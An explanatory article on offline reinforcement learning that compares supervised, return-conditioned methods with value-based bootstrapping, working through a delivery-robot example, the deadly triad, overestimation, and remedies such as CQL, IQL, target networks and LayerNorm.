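# Stability and capability in supervised and value-based policy improvement

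## What are supervised and value-based policy improvement?

Reinforcement learning is machine learning in which an agent learns to act from rewards, which are numbers that score what happens after each action. The agent may be a game-playing program, a robot or a language model. No teacher supplies the correct action, so the agent has only a record of what it or another agent did and how well that went. The designer needs a procedure that uses this record to improve the agent's behaviour.

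Two families of methods do this. Supervised methods treat the record as a set of worked examples and train a neural network to reproduce the better ones, as one trains an image classifier on labelled photographs. Value-based methods learn to predict how much reward will follow from each situation or action, update those predictions from one another, and then favour the actions with high predictions. Researchers often describe supervised methods as easier to train and value-based methods as better at long plans. An example small enough to work through by hand shows why one might expect this.

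### A robot with two routes

Suppose a delivery robot starts at a charging dock and has to reach a mailroom. Its first move takes it into a corridor. There it can turn left into the lobby, which is one move from the mailroom, or right into a courtyard, which is three moves from the mailroom through a side passage and a back door. Every move earns a reward of −1, except the move into the mailroom, which earns +10.

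The places are the states, the moves are the actions, and one trip is an episode. The return is the sum of the rewards over the episode, or from a given step to its end. A trip through the lobby has a return of −1 − 1 + 10 = 8, and a trip through the courtyard has a return of 6. The horizon is the number of decisions over which an action's consequences have to be tracked, which is three on the short route and five on the long one. Many algorithms also multiply each reward by a discount factor γ (a number between 0 and 1) once for every step of delay. Here γ is 1, so the returns stay the same.

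A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that gives the probability of each action in each state. Let the robot's present policy toss a fair coin in the corridor. Three quantities then describe how well it is doing:

- Q(s, a) is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. In the corridor, Q is 9 for turning left and 7 for turning right.
- V(s) is the return to expect from state s, averaged over the policy's own choices. For the corridor it is 8, and for the dock it is 7.
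- The advantage is Q minus V, or how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. Turning left has an advantage of +1, turning right −1.

Policy improvement means replacing a policy with one whose expected return is higher. By a basic theorem, a new policy does at least as well as the old one from every state if its choice in each state has a Q at least as large as V there, where Q and V are those of the old policy. So a robot that always turns left must do at least as well as the coin-tossing robot, and in fact the value of the dock rises from 7 to 8. The theorem needs the true Q, though, and a learning agent only has estimates. Anyone who learns a value function (also called a critic) has to decide what to train those estimates towards.

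### Two kinds of target

The true values satisfy a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ V(s′) ], where V(s′) = Σ π(a′ | s′) Q(s′, a′), summed over the actions a′

Here r is the reward for the move, s′ is the state it leads to, E is an average over whatever chance there is in the environment, and π(a′ | s′) is the probability that the policy takes action a′ in s′. In words, an action is worth its immediate reward plus the value of the place where it lands. A Bellman backup turns the equation into an instruction: compute the right-hand side from the current estimates, and move the left-hand side towards it. Q-learning, the best-known value-based algorithm, uses a version that replaces the policy's average with the best available action:

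Q(s, a) ← r + γ · (the largest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′)

Bootstrapping means training a value estimate towards a target that itself contains a value estimate. Temporal-difference (TD) learning covers methods that bootstrap from sampled experience. The alternative is to wait until the episode ends and use the return that actually followed, called the Monte Carlo return, as the target.

Take one trip through the lobby, early in training, when the robot's value estimates are still poor:

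| State | Current estimate of V | Reward for the next move | Monte Carlo target | Bootstrapped target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dock | 4 | −1 | 8 | −1 + 6 = 5 |
| Corridor | 6 | −1 | 9 | −1 + 7 = 6 |
| Lobby | 7 | +10 | 10 | 10 + 0 = 10 |

The true value of the dock under the coin-tossing policy is 7. The Monte Carlo target of 8 is too high because the coin came up left on this trip, and averaging over many trips would remove that error. The bootstrapped target of 5 is too low because the corridor's estimate is too low, so more trips help only as that estimate improves. The basic tradeoff is that Monte Carlo targets vary with every chance event until the end of the episode, while bootstrapped targets are affected by errors in the current value function.

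Bootstrapping also changes how fast a distant reward affects an early decision. If each estimate moves halfway to its target, the lobby rises from 7 to 8.5 after this trip, but the corridor stays at 6 because its target did not yet reflect the lobby's increase. The corridor rises to 6.75 on a second identical trip, and the +10 affects the dock's target only on the third. With Monte Carlo returns, the +10 affects all three estimates after one trip.

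The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates the reasons to bootstrap with a commuter who keeps re-estimating the drive home. On leaving the highway, the driver expects another 15 minutes but gets stuck behind a slow truck and takes 23. A Monte Carlo update counts all 8 extra minutes as error in the estimate made at the highway exit. A bootstrapped update uses the driver's next estimate instead, made ten minutes later with ten minutes expected to remain, so the error is only 5 minutes. The chapter remarks that the truck was probably just bad luck, which is a reason to prefer the smaller correction. On another day, the driver is in a traffic jam 25 minutes after leaving work and expects 25 minutes more. A bootstrapping learner can immediately raise its original 30-minute estimate towards 50, while a Monte Carlo learner has to wait until the driver gets home.

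If the estimates stay fixed during an episode and there is no discounting, the Monte Carlo error at any state equals the sum of the one-step errors from that state to the end of the episode. On the robot's trip, the one-step errors are 1, 0 and 3, which add up to 4, the difference between the dock's Monte Carlo target of 8 and its estimate of 4. Bootstrapping assigns each part of this error to the step where it arose.

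### From copying to bootstrapping

Now give the designer a log of 100 trips, half through the lobby and half through the courtyard, and no chance to collect more. This setting is offline reinforcement learning, and the policy that produced the log is the behaviour policy. The main methods form a line, from those that only copy to those that rely on bootstrapped values throughout:

1. Behaviour cloning trains the policy to copy the logged actions whatever their return, and so reproduces the coin toss.
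2. Filtered behaviour cloning copies only the best episodes, here the fifty trips with a return of 8, and so always turns left.
3. Return-conditioned supervised learning, which Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, carried out with the kind of network used for language models, learns which actions went with which returns and then requests the actions that go with a high one.
4. Weighted regression with Monte Carlo returns copies every action but gives more weight to those with a higher observed advantage, which in this log (with a common exponential weighting) raises the probability of turning left from 50% to about 88%.
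5. Weighted regression with a bootstrapped critic, as in *AWAC* (2020), keeps the weighted copying but takes the advantages from a Q-function trained by TD learning.
6. Q-learning and actor-critic methods train Q towards bootstrapped targets, and then either take the action with the highest Q or train a separate policy, the actor, to choose actions that the critic scores highly.

Strictly speaking, the first four entries do not bootstrap. Behaviour cloning ignores the returns, while the other three use them to select, label or weight the examples. *RvS* (Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2021) groups conditional, filtered and weighted imitation together as "RL via supervised learning", which is reasonable as long as one checks where the weights come from.

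Weighted regression shows why that check matters. *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) builds its algorithm from two supervised steps, one that fits a value function to returns and another that fits the policy to weighted actions. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists the method with Monte Carlo advantages. But Peng and colleagues found Monte Carlo returns too noisy and mostly used TD(λ), which bootstraps by blending observed rewards with value estimates from the previous iteration. They report that Monte Carlo returns also worked, with somewhat worse results. The algorithm's place on the line therefore depends on how returns are estimated, a setting that a reader of the results could easily miss.

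An algorithm can be both supervised and value-based, as *AWAC* is. It updates its policy by weighted maximum likelihood, which is supervised learning, and trains its critic by bootstrapping. "Supervised" here describes policy extraction, the step that turns a value function into a policy, while "value-based" describes how the algorithm learns the values. If such an algorithm trains badly, one has to check both parts before attributing the problem to either family.

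Some methods, such as REINFORCE, do not belong on the line. REINFORCE is the simplest policy-gradient algorithm. It runs the current policy to the end of an episode, then adjusts the probability of each action in proportion to the return that followed, usually after subtracting a baseline such as the average return from that state. It has no bootstrapped target, so it is not value-based in the sense used here, and it is not copying either. In the corridor, with a baseline of 8, a left turn gets a weight of +1 and a right turn gets −1, so the update lowers the probability of the right turn. Weighted regression gives even a bad action a small positive weight, so the network still trains to imitate it a little. REINFORCE also needs fresh trips from the current policy, whereas all six methods above can at least be run on an old log.

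These critic-free methods are important for language models, and they don't fit a simple division between stable supervised learning and unstable value learning. Peng and colleagues describe policy-gradient methods as "notoriously unstable", although the simplest of them use no bootstrapping. Removing the critic's bootstrapped targets may remove one cause of instability but not the others.

### Three meanings of "stable"

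The word "stable" covers at least three different properties, and much of the argument for supervised methods slides from one to another.

Training is stable when it does not diverge, collapse suddenly, or depend strongly on the random seed or the settings. Researchers measure stability by running the same training several times and comparing the runs. Stability is the property that bootstrapping most directly threatens, because an error in one estimate can enter the target for another.

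Training is forecastable if small runs predict the result of a large one. A developer who trains at three sizes and finds a regular trend can plan the fourth. Training that never diverges isn't necessarily forecastable, because every run might finish smoothly at a level nobody could have guessed. Emmons and colleagues ran a related test on simulated kitchen tasks for a robot arm, forecasting from loss rather than from the size of a run. They trained on 80% of each of three datasets, under two different settings, and checked whether the prediction error on the remaining 20% tracked the agent's eventual score. It did, but so much more strongly in some datasets than in others that they advise against relying on it to choose settings. The result is a warning for both kinds of forecast, because even a low, steady supervised loss measures how well the network predicts logged actions, not how well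 the agent performs in the environment.

Behavioural predictability is how well people can foresee what the finished agent will do, including in situations that were not in the data. Return conditioning seems to offer some of this because the operator sets the target, but the target may lie outside the data. In the log above, no trip from the dock returned more than 8, so nothing in the training determines what the network does if the operator requests 20. Rawat (2026) explains more generally in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that a request far above any return in the data calls for extrapolation, and that the training objective does not constrain the policy there. Bista (2026) adds in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that a high target return does not guarantee safety, since the high-return episodes in a log may themselves be rare, noisy or unsafe. In either case,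 the network could surprise its operator even if every training run had gone well.

Predictable behaviour doesn't require stable training either. For example, Q-learning might diverge on four seeds out of five and on the fifth produce a robot that always turns left in the corridor. The training is unstable, but that robot's behaviour in the corridor is easy to predict.

*When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) runs these meanings together. Its introduction describes supervised deep learning as approaches that "tend to be stable, and scale well with compute and data", while reinforcement learning results are sensitive to settings and hard to replicate. It presents return conditioning as part of an effort to make reinforcement learning as "well-behaved" as supervised learning. This is a fair enough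 summary of why researchers became interested, but to serve as evidence it would have to be split into separate claims about divergence, scaling and replication, none of which concerns what a trained agent does in an unfamiliar building.

### The two claims

The first claim is that supervised methods improve stability. The best support for it in principle comes from how the methods are trained. Chen and colleagues argue that sequence modelling avoids bootstrapping and thereby removes one member of the "deadly triad", three ingredients whose combination can make value learning diverge. Emmons and colleagues write that value-based methods tend to need complex tricks and delicate tuning. These arguments give a reason to expect fewer diverging runs, but only weak grounds for expecting better forecasts, and almost none for expecting an agent whose behaviour people can predict. Even for training,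 the claim needs some care, because a method that doesn't diverge can still be hard to tune. Emmons and colleagues also found that their supervised policies depended heavily on network capacity, regularisation and the choice of what to condition on.

The second claim is that supervised methods give up long-horizon ability in exchange. Brandfonbrener and colleagues attribute this loss to learning from whole trajectories rather than single transitions. Return conditioning needs examples in which everything went well from start to finish, and in some problems the number of episodes needed to find one grows exponentially with the horizon. A Bellman backup works on single transitions, so it can support stitching, which means combining parts of different episodes into a course of action that no single episode contains.

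Chen and colleagues expect nearly the opposite. They argue that Bellman backups pass rewards back slowly, as when the reward did not reach the robot's dock until the third trip, and that distracting signals can distort them. A transformer with the whole recent history as input can link an action directly to a much later reward. They also see an advantage in not needing discounting, which can make an agent short-sighted.

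The disagreement is partly about what "long-horizon" means. It can mean connecting a late reward to an early action within one recorded episode, or assembling a plan from episodes that each contain only part of it. Chen and colleagues are mostly concerned with the first problem, and Brandfonbrener and colleagues with whether the data contain a complete good example. Both could be right. If so, we can learn little about either family from a score on a "long-horizon" benchmark without knowing which of the two problems the benchmark poses.

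## Why can bootstrapped value learning become unstable?

In the robot example, a wrong estimate for the corridor produced a wrong target for the dock, but the errors were temporary because each place had its own value, the robot kept visiting every place, and every trip ended with a real reward that corrected the last estimate. Deep reinforcement learning usually doesn't keep a separate value for each state, and often doesn't keep visiting every state. An error in an estimate can then feed back into that same estimate and grow.

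Researchers trace the instability to three ingredients, known as the deadly triad, which Chen and colleagues hoped to escape with sequence modelling. The first is bootstrapping. The second is function approximation, in which one set of parameters, such as a neural network's weights, produces the values of all states, so changing one value changes others. The third is off-policy data, which covers states and actions in different proportions from the policy being evaluated. Q-learning is off-policy because it estimates the value of the best actions while learning from whatever actions the agent took.

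### Two states and one weight

van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, explain the danger with a tiny example by John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy. A first state leads to a second, and all rewards are 0. The learner has one weight, w, and estimates the value of the first state as w and of the second as 2w. Both true values are 0, so w = 0 would be exactly right.

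Suppose the learner updates only the first state. The bootstrapped target is γ · 2w and the present estimate is w, so the error is (2γ − 1)w. With step size α, each update gives

w ← w · [1 + α(2γ − 1)]

For α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the multiplier is 1.098. Starting from 1, w reaches about 2.5 after 10 updates and about 11,500 after 100. Each update moves the first estimate towards its target, but it also raises the target twice as fast, because both depend on the same weight. This growth occurs for any discount above 1/2, and a smaller step size only slows it.

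Removing any one ingredient stops it:

- Without bootstrapping, the target is the observed return, 0. Each update multiplies w by 0.9, which leaves about 0.00003 after 100 updates.
- Without function approximation, the two states have separate values. The second stays at its initial 2, and the first climbs to 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 and stops. Both are still wrong, because nothing updates the second state, but neither grows further.
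- Without off-policy data, the learner also updates the second state whenever it occurs. In the full example that state repeats until the episode ends. Each repeat multiplies w by 0.996 and the final step multiplies it by 0.6, so a complete episode shrinks w to at most 66% of its previous size.

Van Hasselt and colleagues note that updating the two states equally often is not enough for stability if the discount is high. The updates have to match how often the policy visits each state.

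Rawat states that any two of the ingredients are safe together, and contrasts Leemon Baird's six-state example from 1995, which has all three and diverges, with Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, TD-Gammon. TD-Gammon combined bootstrapping with a neural network but learned from its own games, so its data were on-policy, and it succeeded. The rule holds for linear approximators like the single weight above, but does not always hold for neural networks. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (Gallici, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) derives separate conditions for off-policy data and for nonlinear approximation. Violating either one can make TD learning unstable, so on-policy data alone do not guarantee that a deep critic will converge.

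The same feedback appears in a formula for full networks. Qiao, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *AdamO*, analyse training late enough that the network's features have nearly stopped changing. The errors then grow or shrink according to the matrix

S = γ K(X′, X) − K(X, X)

K(X, X) measures how much an update changes the estimates it is meant to correct, and K(X′, X) measures how much it changes the estimates inside the targets. In the two-state example these are 1 and 2, so S is 2γ − 1, the growth term above. Supervised learning has fixed labels, so the K(X′, X) term vanishes, and the remaining term cannot amplify errors if the step size is small enough. This is the clearest theoretical reason to expect copying methods to train without diverging.

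### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

The maximum in Q-learning's target also biases value estimates upward. Suppose a state has ten actions, all truly worth 0, and each estimate has independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the largest of the ten averages about 1.54 because the maximum selects the estimate with the highest error. The backup then carries this error into the preceding state's estimate. If every state had ten such actions and the noise never averaged out, then with a discount factor of 0.99 the bias b would settle at about 152, the solution to b = 0.99(b + 1.54).

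Overestimating every action's value by the same amount would do little harm, since the agent only compares actions. In practice the overestimation is uneven and tends to be largest where the estimates are noisiest. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) studied DQN, the deep Q-learning program that had learned to play Atari video games from the screen. They found substantial overestimation in some games and showed that it lowered performance.

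*Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a further source of instability that does not depend on noise. When an action earns a reward, training raises its value in that state. The next state looks similar to the network, so the same action's value rises there too. The maximum is then more likely to select that action for the target, which raises the original value again. If this repeats endlessly, the estimate approaches r/(1 − γ), or 100 for a reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, even if the reward came only once. The paper's evidence is that in the game *Alien* the best-rated next action matched the previous action unusually often. This fits the proposal, but it could also reflect good play, since a good player of *Alien* moves in one direction for many frames.

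The overestimation in these calculations is bounded, so it is not divergence, but it introduces errors that the kind of feedback in the two-state example can amplify.

### Actions that the data never tried

An agent that can still act can correct its overestimates, because it tries the actions it overestimates and lowers their values when the results are worse than predicted. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) explains why a fixed dataset removes this correction. Training adjusts Q only for actions in the data, but the target uses Q for the action the current policy prefers, which may not appear in the data. The resulting mistakes are called extrapolation errors.

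Suppose the delivery robot has a third option in the corridor, returning to the dock, which appears in none of the 100 logged trips. Its true value is at most 7, because the move loses 1 and the best trip from the dock returns 8. If the network happens to estimate it at 12, the target for the dock becomes −1 + 12 = 11, and a robot that follows these estimates will go back and forth between the dock and the corridor forever, losing 1 with every move. If the robot could collect new trips, trying this move a few times would bring the estimate below the 9 for turning left. The log has no data on the move to correct the estimate, and a thousand more trips of the same two kinds would not add any.

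Taking the maximum over actions makes this worse than ordinary prediction error, because it favours actions whose values are overestimated. Kumar and colleagues add that during training the problem affects only actions, since every state in a backup comes from the dataset. Once deployed, the policy may also reach states that are not in the dataset.

### How often deep networks diverge

Van Hasselt and colleagues measured how often value estimates diverge in practice. They trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games with 336 combinations of settings, three times each. They clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 and used a discount of 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100 in size. They counted any run whose estimates exceeded that bound as "soft divergence".

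By this measure, 61% of the plain Q-learning runs diverged, and the figure was 94% among those that bootstrapped after a single step. No run in the experiment grew until the numbers overflowed, but overflow is a lenient test. The optimiser, Adam, limits how far each weight can move in one update, so values can keep growing for a long time without overflowing. It is more informative that estimates often rose above a million and then fell back below 100. The two-state example can do the same if it has a second adjustable parameter, with values that first explode and then converge to the right answer.

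*Towards Characterizing Divergence in Deep Q-Learning* (Achiam, Knight and Abbeel, 2019) nevertheless calls divergence the most common failure of deep Q-learning. The two accounts are compatible, because this paper counts unrealistically high values as divergence even if they stop growing. In the Atari experiments, runs with soft divergence tended to score worse. Some still played reasonably well with values around 1,000, presumably because the values still ranked the actions roughly correctly.

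Most of the predictions based on the triad held. Bootstrapping after ten steps instead of one cut soft divergence in plain Q-learning from 94% to 21%. Replaying surprising transitions more often, which makes the data more off-policy, raised it from 52% to 77%. Larger networks were expected to diverge less because they would behave more like separate table entries, but 67% of runs with larger networks diverged, against 53% with small ones. Larger networks also produced the best scores.

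Even without any of this, a critic can be badly wrong because small one-step errors add up over a long episode, as Xu, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) show in *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning*.

### Slower targets and lower estimates

The oldest remedy in deep Q-learning is the target network, a copy of the value network that the learner uses only to compute targets and refreshes at intervals. In the two-state example, a copy frozen at w₀ fixes the target at 1.98w₀, and w settles there. With a refresh every 100 updates, w grows 1.98-fold per hundred updates instead of 11,500-fold. The target network therefore only slows the divergence in this example. Theorists have proved stability for some algorithms with target networks, but the guarantees reviewed in *Target Updates May Stabilize Linear Q-Learning* (2026) also require, for example, truncated estimates or assumptions about the approximator.

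The drawback is that the targets are out of date. *Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between stability and recency. Experiments in *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (2026) illustrate the trade-off for Q-learning with a table of values. Learning sometimes failed entirely with short refresh intervals, was fast but then levelled off with medium ones, and was slow but succeeded with long ones.

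Double estimators address the bias of the maximum by using one set of estimates to choose the action and another to score it. If the two sets of errors in the ten-action example were independent, the chosen action's score would average 0 instead of 1.54. In deep Q-learning, the second set usually comes from the target network, whose errors resemble those of the first, so some bias remains. Even so, double Q-learning had a soft-divergence rate of only about 10% in the Atari experiments. A version that corrected the bias but took its values from the network being trained still diverged in 33% of runs, which suggests that bias correction and target networks reduce divergence in partly different ways.

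A more cautious variant trains two critics and uses the lower value. For one action with a true value of 0 and the same noise as before, the lower of the two estimates averages −0.56. This replaces overestimation with underestimation, so the learner may neglect good actions.

With a fixed dataset, even this caution can fail completely. Kumar and colleagues trained agents on logs from a simulated one-legged robot, the hopper, and subtracted the return each policy really obtained from the value its critic predicted:

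| Dataset | Lowest of 2 critics | Lowest of 20 critics | Conservative Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium and expert | +3.7 million | +24,050 | −43 |
| Mixed | +15 million | +2,470 | −11 |
| Medium | +26 trillion | +885,000 | −7 |

All twenty critics learned from the same log, so they could all be wrong about the same missing actions.

### Pessimism and staying within the data

Conservative Q-learning (CQL), the method in the last column, lowers the values of actions that the data do not support. It adds a penalty to the usual squared TD error:

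c · [ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_data) ]

The sum runs over all actions, a_data is the logged action, and c sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is close to the highest Q in the state, so reducing the penalty lowers the highest estimate and raises the estimate for the logged action. In the robot's corridor, with estimates of 9 for left, 7 for right and 12 for going back, the penalty lowers the estimate for going back with a gradient of size 0.95c and raises those for left and right with gradients of size 0.45c and 0.49c.

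CQL's penalty raises some values, so not every estimate is pessimistic. Kumar and colleagues prove that, for large enough c, the average estimate over the policy's own actions is no higher than the policy's true value. Their proofs cover tables, linear approximators and some nonlinear ones, but they leave a rigorous analysis of deep networks open.

Pessimism hurts performance most when the data are poor, because CQL lowers the estimated value of untried actions, even excellent ones. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tested CQL on two simulated robots with mixtures of expert and random data, and its performance fell as the random share rose. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2025) classes CQL with methods that keep the new policy statistically close to the behaviour policy, and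 derives a limit on how far such a policy can improve. At a discount of 0.99, the limit is so loose that it rules out little unless the two policies are nearly identical, so the experiments with random data are better evidence that pessimism hurts performance.

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoids asking about missing actions at all. Its critic has two parts. One fits V(s) to the Q-values of the logged actions by minimising an asymmetric squared error:

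| τ − 1(u < 0) | · u², where u = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The indicator 1(u < 0) equals 1 when Q is below V and 0 otherwise, so logged actions with Q above V get weight τ and those with Q below V get 1 − τ. The result is an expectile, which equals the mean at τ = 0.5 and approaches the value of the best logged action as τ approaches 1. The other part trains Q(s, a) towards r + γV(s′) with a squared error. Keeping the parts separate matters when the environment is random, because an expectile taken directly over the targets would also favour actions that were merely followed by good luck.

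In the robot's log, left (9) and right (7) are equally common. V for the corridor depends only on these two values, not on the false 12 for going back, and equals 7 + 2τ. That is 8 for τ = 0.5, 8.8 for τ = 0.9, and close to their maximum of 9 for τ near 1.

IQL can't discover a good action that is missing from the log, and it works poorly when good actions are rare. If only 1% of the logged trips had turned left, τ = 0.9 would give the corridor a value of about 7.2. Raising τ would help, but the estimate would then depend on very few trips. Mao and colleagues make the same criticism and suggest a compromise that lets targets use actions within a small distance of logged ones. IQL also still bootstraps, and it keeps a target network and uses the lower of two critics' estimates. Staying within the data removes extrapolation error over actions, but all three parts of the triad remain.

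### Changing how the network represents values

*Stop Regressing* (Farebrother, Orbay et al., 2024) keeps the same target but changes how the network fits it. The critic divides a fixed range of possible values into bins and outputs a probability for each. Q is the average of the bin values, weighted by these probabilities. Training spreads each target over several neighbouring bins and replaces squared error with cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. Over 6.25 million updates of CQL on a tenth of a logged Atari dataset, performance deteriorated with squared error but stayed generally stable with this method.

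Values cannot leave the chosen range, so they cannot grow without limit. This is apparently not the main benefit, because the same bounded output trained with squared error brought no improvement. One proposed explanation for part of the gain is less overfitting to noisy targets. Consistent with this, the two losses performed about equally on Atari games with the randomness removed. The method has few drawbacks, but the designer has to know the range of returns in advance and choose how widely to spread each target.

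Gallici and colleagues go further and drop the target network. They use LayerNorm, which rescales the signals inside a layer, for each input, to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The two-state example shows roughly why this helps. The weight grew because the second state's feature was twice the size of the first's. If both features had size 1, the multiplier would be 1 + 0.1(0.99 − 1) = 0.999, and w would slowly shrink. (With a single feature the states would then be indistinguishable, but a real layer has hundreds.)

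In a wide enough network, LayerNorm provably makes the nonlinear instability negligible and bounds the off-policy instability, which a small penalty on the weights can then cancel. With both in place, TD learning converges if the step sizes shrink suitably. In a test on Baird's example, LayerNorm provided most of the stability, and the penalty alone made little difference.

The proof shows that learning converges, but not that the resulting values are accurate, and a large penalty would pull every estimate towards 0. The complete algorithm, PQN, also relied on more than LayerNorm. It collects new experience from many copies of a simulator at once, which keeps the data close to the current policy but is impossible with a fixed log. In the Atari tests, it also did markedly better when its targets included several steps of observed reward, which reduces bootstrapping.

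Rawat recounts that Baird had proposed a more direct fix, which performs true gradient descent on the squared Bellman error. This method is guaranteed to converge, but to a different solution from that of TD learning.

### What remains unstable

Work from 2026 shows that critics still diverge when these protections are missing or the data are narrow. Qiao and colleagues followed an offline actor-critic algorithm, TD3+BC, on two tasks. The critic's loss converged for a simulated walker, but exploded when the algorithm learned from human demonstrations of a robot hand turning a pen. The dominant term of S moved towards instability as the loss grew. Their remedy changes the optimiser to keep the weight matrices closer to orthogonal, which limits how much an update to one value changes others. It improved stability and returns across several offline algorithms.

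In *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent counts of unstable runs, though from a deliberate stress test. They trained Soft Actor-Critic, a standard algorithm for simulated robots, with unusually wide critics, no normalisation and four updates per step of experience. They automatically stopped any run whose critic loss passed 100 million or whose average value passed a million. This happened in 31 of 64 runs on a walking robot and 11 of 32 on a four-legged one, but in none of the 40 runs on three other robots. Critics of ordinary size stayed bounded on the walking robot even with sixteen updates per step, at least over the shorter training period tested.

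The walking runs differed only in their random seed, so a developer who trained once would have had a roughly even chance of seeing a divergence. Longer training would probably have produced more divergences, because values were still rising at the end of 30 of the 33 runs that did not trigger the guard. Early growth in the values helped predict which runs would fail first, much more reliably on the four-legged robot than on the walker.

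LayerNorm prevented the failures in a direct comparison on the walking robot, where the guard stopped 17 of 32 runs without LayerNorm and none of the 32 with it. However, the runs with LayerNorm ended with a lower median return. LayerNorm had improved scores in Gallici and colleagues' Atari tests, so the lower return may be specific to the task or the settings. According to *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), LayerNorm stops values from diverging when the critic evaluates unfamiliar actions, but does not fully correct its estimates for those actions.

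## How does asking for a high return improve a policy, and when does it fail?

Target networks, pessimism and LayerNorm limit the critic's errors, while return-conditioned supervised learning uses no critic. It treats every logged episode as a correct demonstration of how to get the return that episode got.

In *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (2019), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed training an agent to take a desired return as input and output an action. The name refers to reversing the roles in a Q-function, which takes an action and predicts a return. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues turned the idea into a working algorithm in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The method works because, as Kumar, Peng and Levine observed in *Reward-Conditioned Policies* (2019), a poor episode is still an optimal example of how to get the reward it received, even though it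 is a bad example of maximising reward.

Chen and colleagues applied the idea to fixed logs with the Decision Transformer in 2021. Emmons and colleagues then showed that a plain two-layer network could compete with it. Rawat takes this as a sign that the performance comes from the conditioning rather than the transformer. The plain network's performance depends on its capacity, probably because it has to represent good, mediocre and bad behaviour at once. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes such a model as a family of policies, one for each return the operator might request.

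### Training and running the model

Training starts by labelling each logged step with its return-to-go, g, which is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the episode. The network then learns to predict the logged action from the state and this label, by minimising

L(π) = − Σ log π(a_t | s_t, g_t), summed over all steps of all logged episodes

For continuous actions, such as the forces in a robot's joints, the Decision Transformer instead minimises the squared difference between predicted and logged actions. It also takes recent history as input, typically the last 30 steps in Atari games, with a return-to-go, a state and an action for each step.

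At run time the future rewards are unknown, so the operator supplies the label:

1. The operator chooses a target return for the episode.
2. The network outputs action probabilities for the current state and target, and the agent acts on them.
3. The program subtracts the reward received from the target.
4. The agent repeats steps 2 and 3 until the episode ends.

Suppose the operator of the delivery robot requests a return of 8 at the dock. The first move earns −1, so the request rises to 9 in the corridor. Every logged trip that earned 9 from the corridor onward turned left there, so the robot turns left. That move also earns −1, which raises the request to 10 in the lobby, and the final reward of 10 brings it to 0. If the operator had requested 6 at the dock, the request would have been 7 in the corridor, and the robot would have turned right.

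This procedure does not bootstrap. The network's targets are logged actions and its inputs include sums of logged rewards, all of which stay fixed while the weights change. An update therefore cannot move its own target, unlike in the example with two states and one weight. Upside-down reinforcement learning also collects new episodes during training, but the target for an old step is still the action the agent took there.

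The Decision Transformer's input contains all the recent requests, and Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Return-to-Go for Efficient Decision Transformer*, argue that only the latest one is useful. Two successive requests differ by the reward received between them, so the full list contains the same information as the latest request plus the past rewards. In the standard model of a partly hidden environment, the agent infers the hidden state from its observations and actions alone, and past rewards add nothing. (This assumption would fail for a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown odds, unless the observations included the payouts.)

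Wang and colleagues also found that the old requests hurt performance. Their model gives the transformer only observations and actions, then uses the latest request to rescale and shift its output. It clearly outperformed the original on simulated robots, and its input was one third shorter. But this comparison changes two things, since the model both removes the old requests and feeds in the latest one differently. When they kept the original design and only blocked attention to the old requests, performance improved slightly, so most of the gain seems to come from the new way of feeding in the latest request.

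### The policy that training aims at

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the loss is lowest when the network outputs the true frequency of each action among logged steps with the same state and return. If β is the behaviour policy, Bayes' rule gives this frequency as

π(a | s, g) = β(a | s) · P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

The ideal policy thus multiplies each action's probability under the behaviour policy by how often that action led to the return g, divided by how often g occurred on average. In the robot's corridor, the behaviour policy turns left with probability β = 1/2. Turning left always gives a remaining return of 9, and half of all trips do. Asking for 9 therefore raises the probability of turning left to 1/2 · 1 / (1/2) = 1.

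An action that never appears in the data has β = 0, so the ideal policy never takes it. This rules out the extrapolation error that made a critic rate returning to the dock highest. But the formula gives little credit to an action that leads to a high return only with better play afterwards, because P(g | s, a) assumes that the behaviour policy makes all the later decisions.

The size of the improvement is easiest to see if each episode simply succeeds or fails. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, analyses this case exactly. The probability of success after an action is its Q, so the formula becomes β(a | s) · Q(s, a) / V(s), and the new policy's average advantage in a state satisfies

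average advantage / V(s) = (variance of Q(s, a) over the behaviour policy's actions) / V(s)²

Suppose the behaviour policy chooses equally between two actions, one that succeeds 20% of the time and one that succeeds 80% of the time. A policy that copies only the successful attempts chooses these actions 20% and 80% of the time, which raises the overall success rate from 50% to 68%. If the actions instead succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, copying the successes raises the overall rate only from 50% to 50.005%, which closes 1% of the gap to the best policy.

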